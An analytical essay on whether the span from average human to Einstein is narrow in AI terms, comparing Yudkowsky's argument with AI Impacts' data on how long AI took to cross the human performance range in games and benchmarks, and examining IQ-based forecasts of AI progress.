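In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that the human range of intelligence is narrow. He wrote that in everyday life people picture a scale of intelligence that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a longer one, with a mouse first, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein close together, and much empty space beyond them. He reasoned that all human brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein's may have had minor genetic differences, but Yudkowsky called his distance from the village idiot "tiny, in the space of brain designs".

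When Yudkowsky showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

The essay doesn't predict how quickly AI will improve, but others have used its picture to make forecasts. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which AI is a train that doesn't stop at "Humanville Station". Scott Alexander put dates on the idea in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

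The forecast assumes that a short distance between two brains means engineers can get from one level to the other quickly, but the drawing doesn't show this.

### How long the crossing took in past cases

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, checked the forecast against history. Grace asked how long AI takes to get from the normal human level to Einstein's, and considered past progress more straightforward evidence than brain size. AI Impacts estimated that chess programs took roughly forty years to rise from a rating of 1300 to 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the range of human ratings, and draughts programs took about forty to go from a respectable amateur level to the top.

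The group later examined more cases and revised some of the dates.

| Task | Enters the human range | Reaches the top | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | 1996 (just below experts) | 2016 | 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

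Chess has the most detailed record because players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every point the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and the highest human rating ever at 2882. A program with a rating of about 800 existed in 1957, and in 2006 the program Rybka passed the human range with a rating of 2902, an average gain of 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, an average gain of 47 points a year after passing the human range. If the ratings are roughly right, programs improved at much the same speed before and after they passed the best people. However, the early ratings have no clear source, and the later ones come from a separate list for computers.

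When AI crosses the human range also depends on what counts as the top of it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, nine years before Rybka had the higher rating. In draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook was probably close to the best player by then, but the match doesn't show that it was better.

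Go offers evidence for both a fast and a slow crossing. In 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old who had given it a handicap of eleven stones. Until September 2015 no program had beaten a professional without a handicap, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Alexander once used this jump as evidence for a fast crossing, but programs had improved gradually before it. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) found that programs were already better than beginners by 1987, so they took at least thirty years to cross the whole range, even though they crossed the top end in months.

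The other cases have rougher endpoints. For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) concluded from conversations with programmers that a bot could beat a beginner when the game came out in 1998. The endpoint is a win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a strong professional in 2018, although the page's table labels this level "superhuman". Scientific American reports a later test with better human data, in which AlphaStar played anonymously on a public server with its reaction speed limited to that of experienced players. After 27 days of training, it ranked in the top 0.5% of players on the European server. The 27 days cover only the training of one system, which researchers needed two decades to learn how to build.

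Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says that software for diagnosing this eye disease took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates on the page are twenty years apart. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases, more than the 82% that eye doctors caught on average, but it raised a false alarm for 16.5% of healthy eyes, compared with 5% for the doctors. Google's 2016 system caught 97.5% of cases and raised a false alarm for 6.6% of healthy eyes. This case covers only a small part of the human range, since nobody compared the software with untrained people.

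Image recognition is the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) looks at a contest that gives a program five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained volunteers named between 74% and 89% of the objects correctly, with a median of 81%. The better of two trained annotators scored 94.9%. The best program passed the volunteers' median in 2012 and the better annotator's score in 2015. The sample is too small to show where the true human range begins or ends, but a crossing time of thirty years would be hard to reconcile with these results.

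### Why these cases may overstate the time

Most of the tasks on which AI crossed the human range slowly are games, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and the human range in games is unusually wide. Some people have studied chess for twenty years and others learned the rules last week, whereas few people practise a task like naming dog breeds in photographs.

A reader of Slate Star Codex suggested another source of bias, which is that we compare people with computers only when both have a chance of winning. Nobody holds contests in adding up spreadsheets, because computers have been far ahead for decades. Another reader replied that this explains why people and AI are often at a similar level in the tasks we compare, but not why AI then takes so long to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. The reply is right about any one task, but choosing tasks this way can still make slow crossings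 seem more common than they are. Suppose that AI crosses the human range in two years on half of all tasks and in forty years on the other half, and that the crossings begin at random times. At any given moment, about 95% (40/42) of the tasks on which AI is within the human range will be slow ones, so anyone looking for interesting contests between people and machines will mostly find those.

Chess is a poor guide to the pace of current AI if current AI relies more on learning than on the kind of search old chess engines used. Those engines mostly searched through possible moves, and the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead. Another reader pointed out that exponentially faster computers therefore let an engine look only a fixed distance further ahead every few years. Strong human players search far fewer moves because they recognise which ones are worth considering.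 AlphaGo learned to do something similar, which may be why it improved so suddenly.

### The argument from harmful mutations

Past crossing times show that the forecast failed in several cases, and *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) offers an explanation of why the reasoning fails. In Grace's analogy, a yard is full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Someone building a car from scratch might conclude that once it can match the slowest rocket car, it will soon match the fastest. But the slowest one may have a broken fuel tank, which takes only an afternoon to repair because the car has already been designed, whereas the builder still has to do the design work.

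The smartest people may have the same basic design as everyone else, with fewer faults, rather than a better design. Children are born with new mutations, some of which harm the brain, and natural selection removes harmful mutations only gradually, so some people always carry more of them than others.

A simple model shows what determines the spread. Suppose that each generation adds U new harmful mutations per person and that selection removes a share s of those already present. The average number per person settles at the point where gains and losses balance, which is U/s. If mutations arise independently, the number varies between people with a standard deviation of √(U/s). If each one lowers performance by an amount d, then

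standard deviation of performance = d √(U/s)

As an illustration, if each generation adds one new mutation, the removal rate is 1% and each mutation lowers IQ by 1.5 points, the average person would carry 100 mutations and the standard deviation would be 15 points. Grace's argument depends on the fact that none of these three quantities measures how hard it would be for an engineer to design a brain. The same spread could appear whether the design was easy or almost impossible to improve, so we can learn little about AI from the spread.

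Grace also applies the narrow-range reasoning to an absurd case. The brain of someone who has just died closely resembles a living one, but AI passed the level of a dead person long ago and did not then quickly surpass living people. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which matters most. Grace agreed, and replied that this is why similar structure is not enough to infer similar performance.

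Mutations may not be the main cause of human differences. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) notes that many people are excellent in some fields and poor in others, such as Alexander, who is brilliant in many fields but bad at mathematics. A fault that affects the whole brain, such as less efficient neurons, should lower nearly every ability. Mutations that affect particular circuits could produce uneven talents, but that would leave the strong correlation between abilities unexplained. Schooling, health and practice also contribute to differences in performance. Grace's conclusion doesn't depend on mutations explaining everything, because these other causes also reveal little about how hard it is to design a better mind.

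The rocket-car analogy is less secure for today's AI systems. A commenter asked Grace whether computers might quickly become better copies of an existing design. She answered that the best AI is by definition the best design available, and that it would be strange to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Language models are a partial counterexample. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had nearly the same design, and most of the improvement came from a larger network and more training. A developer can therefore have a good design but too little computing power to make it perform well.

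### Other explanations for a wide range

Alexander found the historical cases convincing but didn't think mutations solved the puzzle. Even if mutations explain why people differ, the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the difference between an average person and Einstein. He considered several other explanations.

One possible explanation is that the brain did not evolve for chess. Alexander compares it to a powerful gaming computer whose owner can only play Minecraft and has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. The calculator is very slow even though the computer is fast. People who are bad at chess may be using their brains in this roundabout way, while masters who "see" patterns on the board use much more of the available power. If so, the human range should be wide for chess and narrow for tasks our ancestors faced every day. Alexander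 thought self-driving cars were evidence against this, since driving depends on recognising objects and moving among them, but the cars had seemed stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

Alexander also considered that a system might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall performance falls within the human range. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person but may not know what to do on ice. This explains how AI can stay in the human range for years while each part of its performance crosses it quickly. He was still surprised by how often the average fell within that range.

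The explanation Alexander found most complete was that humans are so far beyond other animals that there is plenty of room for differences among people. On an imaginary "zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gained four points a year would match the chimpanzee after five years, then spend most of the next 45 within the human range before matching Einstein. But Alexander worried that if evolution added so much intelligence in a short time, more of the same ingredients may be enough to go much further, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

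*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* distinguishes how well people perform from how well they learn. Magnus Carlsen, who holds the highest human chess rating, has played for hours a day since he was five, so his lead over someone who never plays mostly reflects practice. According to the essay, learning speeds should be much more alike among people with equal background and motivation. AlphaGo learned much more slowly per game than Lee Sedol. It needed about a hundred million games to reach his level, 2,000 times the roughly 50,000 he had played.

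This distinction resolves only part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky's picture fits learning ability better than it fits chess ratings, but the essay accepts that some people can't learn calculus however hard they try, and attributes this to something like a broken part.

The gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and people may also be smaller than it looks. *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that language accounts for much of our advantage, because it lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. Without language, people couldn't reach space any more than chimpanzees can. If most of our lead came from one such step, AI might not be able to repeat it, and might end up as a genius rather than something beyond our understanding. One reply was that AI systems could pass on knowledge far better than people do, because a developer can copy a trained system exactly, while a teacher has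 to start again with every student. AI systems would then have a large advantage as a group, even if no single system was much more intelligent than a person.

### The width depends on the unit

Estimates of the width of the human range differ because Yudkowsky measures differences in brain design, AI Impacts measures performance and years of engineering, and Alexander switches between several units.

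| Unit | From chimpanzees to humans | Among humans |
|---|---|---|
| Time since a common ancestor | six to seven million years | a few hundred thousand years at most |
| Main parts of the brain | almost no difference | almost no difference |
| Brain volume | about 550 cm³ | about 450 cm³ |
| Chess rating | no rating, since chimpanzees can't play | about 2,000 points |
| Time for programs to cross in chess | almost none | 49 years |

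The volumes, from Alexander's essay, compare the largest chimpanzee brain with the smallest in a sample of 46 men, whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cm³. Brain volume predicts intelligence only weakly, so the figures don't show where Einstein falls on a scale of intelligence. The list of brain parts is even less useful. As a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out, mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by this measure even the distance from a mouse to Einstein is tiny.

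People differ much more in output. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Shockley thought that success in research required several abilities at once, such as choosing a good problem and persisting with it. If one person is 50% better than another at each of eight such abilities and the effects multiply, she will produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). People can therefore differ widely in output even if they differ little in each ability. David Wechsler reported such narrow ranges in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). For capacities with a true zero, such as running speed, the best of a thousand people usually did no more than about three times as well as the worst.

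The choice of unit matters even for a single set of test results. Freedom to Tinker (2018), a blog on technology policy, describes a common pattern in which an AI's error rate falls exponentially and crosses a human error rate that stays the same. If the AI's errors halve every h years, the time it needs to get from an error rate of e₁ to a lower rate of e₂ is

T = h × log₂(e₁ / e₂)

In the ImageNet contest, the lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 4.5% in 2015, halving about every 1.9 years. The median human volunteer got 19% wrong and the best annotator 5.1%, a gap of 1.9 halvings. At that rate, AI would cross the gap in 3.6 years, and it actually took about three.

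The annotator scored 14 percentage points higher than the median volunteer, a gap about a sixth as large as the one between random guessing and the volunteer. Measured in halvings of the error rate, the same gap is about four-fifths as large as the one between random guessing and the volunteer. The better unit for a forecast is the one in which AI has advanced at a steady rate, and finding it requires a record of past progress because the anatomy of the brain can't show which unit that is.

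### Recent crossings

Newer AI systems have crossed human levels much faster than chess programs did, at least on the tests below.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 7% (2021) | about 95% (September 2024) | about 3½ years |
| AIME | 12% (May 2024) | 74% (September 2024) | 4 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 months |

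The last score for ARC-AGI-2 comes from OpenAI's own table, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize. In less than a year and a half, AI went from far below the human volunteers' 60% average on ARC-AGI-2 to well above it. The volunteers' individual results could show where a system would rank among them.

ARC-AGI-3 also has human data, measured in number of actions, but its squared scoring makes progress look more sudden than it is. A system that needs three times as many actions as the human baseline scores 11%, and one that needs 26% more actions scores 63%. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's context. That difference is larger than the improvement earlier models made over several months.

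Competition mathematics has the best human records, but for very select groups. The AIME is an exam for American students who did well in an earlier contest. The typical entrant solves about five of the fifteen problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 1.8 on average and its successor o1 solved 11.1, so OpenAI's models went from well below the median entrant to far above it within months. The paper that introduced the MATH benchmark reports scores for only six university students, ranging from 40% to 90%. Google's Minerva reached about 50% in June 2022 and o1 about 95% in September 2024, so AI took a little over two years to go from near the bottom of that small group to above its top score.

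An AI system's percentile among people can stay almost the same while the technology improves a great deal. The International Mathematical Olympiad, which publishes every contestant's score, provides an example. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system scored 28 out of 42, just below the 58 gold medallists among 609 contestants. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35, exactly enough for a gold medal, which about 11% of contestants won. But the 2024 system needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language and took up to three days on some of them, while the 2025 systems read the problems in plain English and kept to the contest's time limit.

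These results count against the claim that AI always takes decades to cross the human range. They don't show that the range is narrow in Yudkowsky's sense, because other things changed between the chess programs and the language models. Companies now spend far more on computing power, and they can use a general method on many tasks instead of writing a new program for each. The measurements also start at different points. The chess record begins with the first complete program, while the ARC Prize Foundation releases a benchmark when models are still failing it. On the first version of ARC-AGI, OpenAI's language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, before o3 reached about 76% that December. Measuring from 2024 would leave out four years of very slow progress.

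Many tests have no data from ordinary people. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* compares machines with people at different skill levels, but found that for some tasks researchers had tested only experts. For those tasks, we can tell when AI passed the experts but not when it entered the human range, so we can't calculate how long it took to cross that range.

AI can cross the human range quickly on single tests without crossing it on all tasks at once. Grace (2015) points out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if skills develop at different rates, an AI with the full set of human skills will be far beyond people in many of them. Machines passed people in arithmetic many decades ago and still trail most adults at housework. If AGI means matching people on every task, it arrives only when the slowest skill reaches human level. Even if AI took only a year to cross the human range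 in each skill, the whole process could last a century, because the crossings begin at different times.

### Forecasts that extend a human scale

Some forecasts assume that AI can keep moving up a human scale at a steady rate. In early 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said AI seemed to gain about one standard deviation of IQ each year. He presented this as a personal impression, not a scientific measurement.

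Taken literally, the rate can't continue for long. Among the world's 8.2 billion people, the rarest score would be an IQ of about 195, or 6.33 standard deviations above the mean. An AI that started at 100 and gained 15 points a year would reach 195 in a little over six years. A year later it would be at 210, a score that about 1 person in 9 trillion would have under a normal distribution. That is many times the number of people who have ever lived. The AI might still be improving, but IQ could no longer measure it because there would be nobody left to rank it against.

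Equal steps in IQ also may not be equal steps in ability. Going from 100 to 115 means passing about 2.8 billion people, and going from 180 to 195 means passing about 400, but these counts don't show which step takes more research.

The measured rate of improvement depends on the test. The best score on TrackingAI's unpublished puzzles rose by 16 points a year between April 2025 and July 2026, which happens to match Altman's estimate. OpenAI's models gained 47 points a year on the public Mensa Norway test between GPT-4 and o3, and roughly 24 a year on AI IQ between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.5. If AI had a single IQ that grew at a steady rate, these figures should be much closer together.

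In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 (2019) with a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) with an elementary-school child and GPT-4 (2023) with a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of similar size by 2027, which would produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher. He admitted that the comparison with people was flawed but thought it was informative.

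Comparing AI models to children of different ages gives a misleading sense of how large another equal jump would be, because mental age stops rising in the teens and there is no later school year to assign to the next model. A scale based on task difficulty can go further. On the W scale of the Woodcock-Johnson tests, the average score rises by 65 points between the ages of 5 and 16. Another 65 points would put a person almost six standard deviations above the average adult, at an IQ of about 189, and only about eleven people alive would be expected to score that high. Readers who imagine a high-school student followed by a graduate and then a professor will picture a much smaller change.

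The age comparisons also described earlier models poorly. GPT-2 could write paragraphs that no preschooler could, but unlike a preschooler, it could not learn a new game and remember it the next day, or find objects around the house. Aschenbrenner based his prediction on estimates of how much training computation and better algorithms had contributed to past models. He assumed that growth in both would continue and bring similar gains. Researchers can check this reasoning without the age comparisons, by measuring growth in computation and algorithms and testing whether new models can do research.
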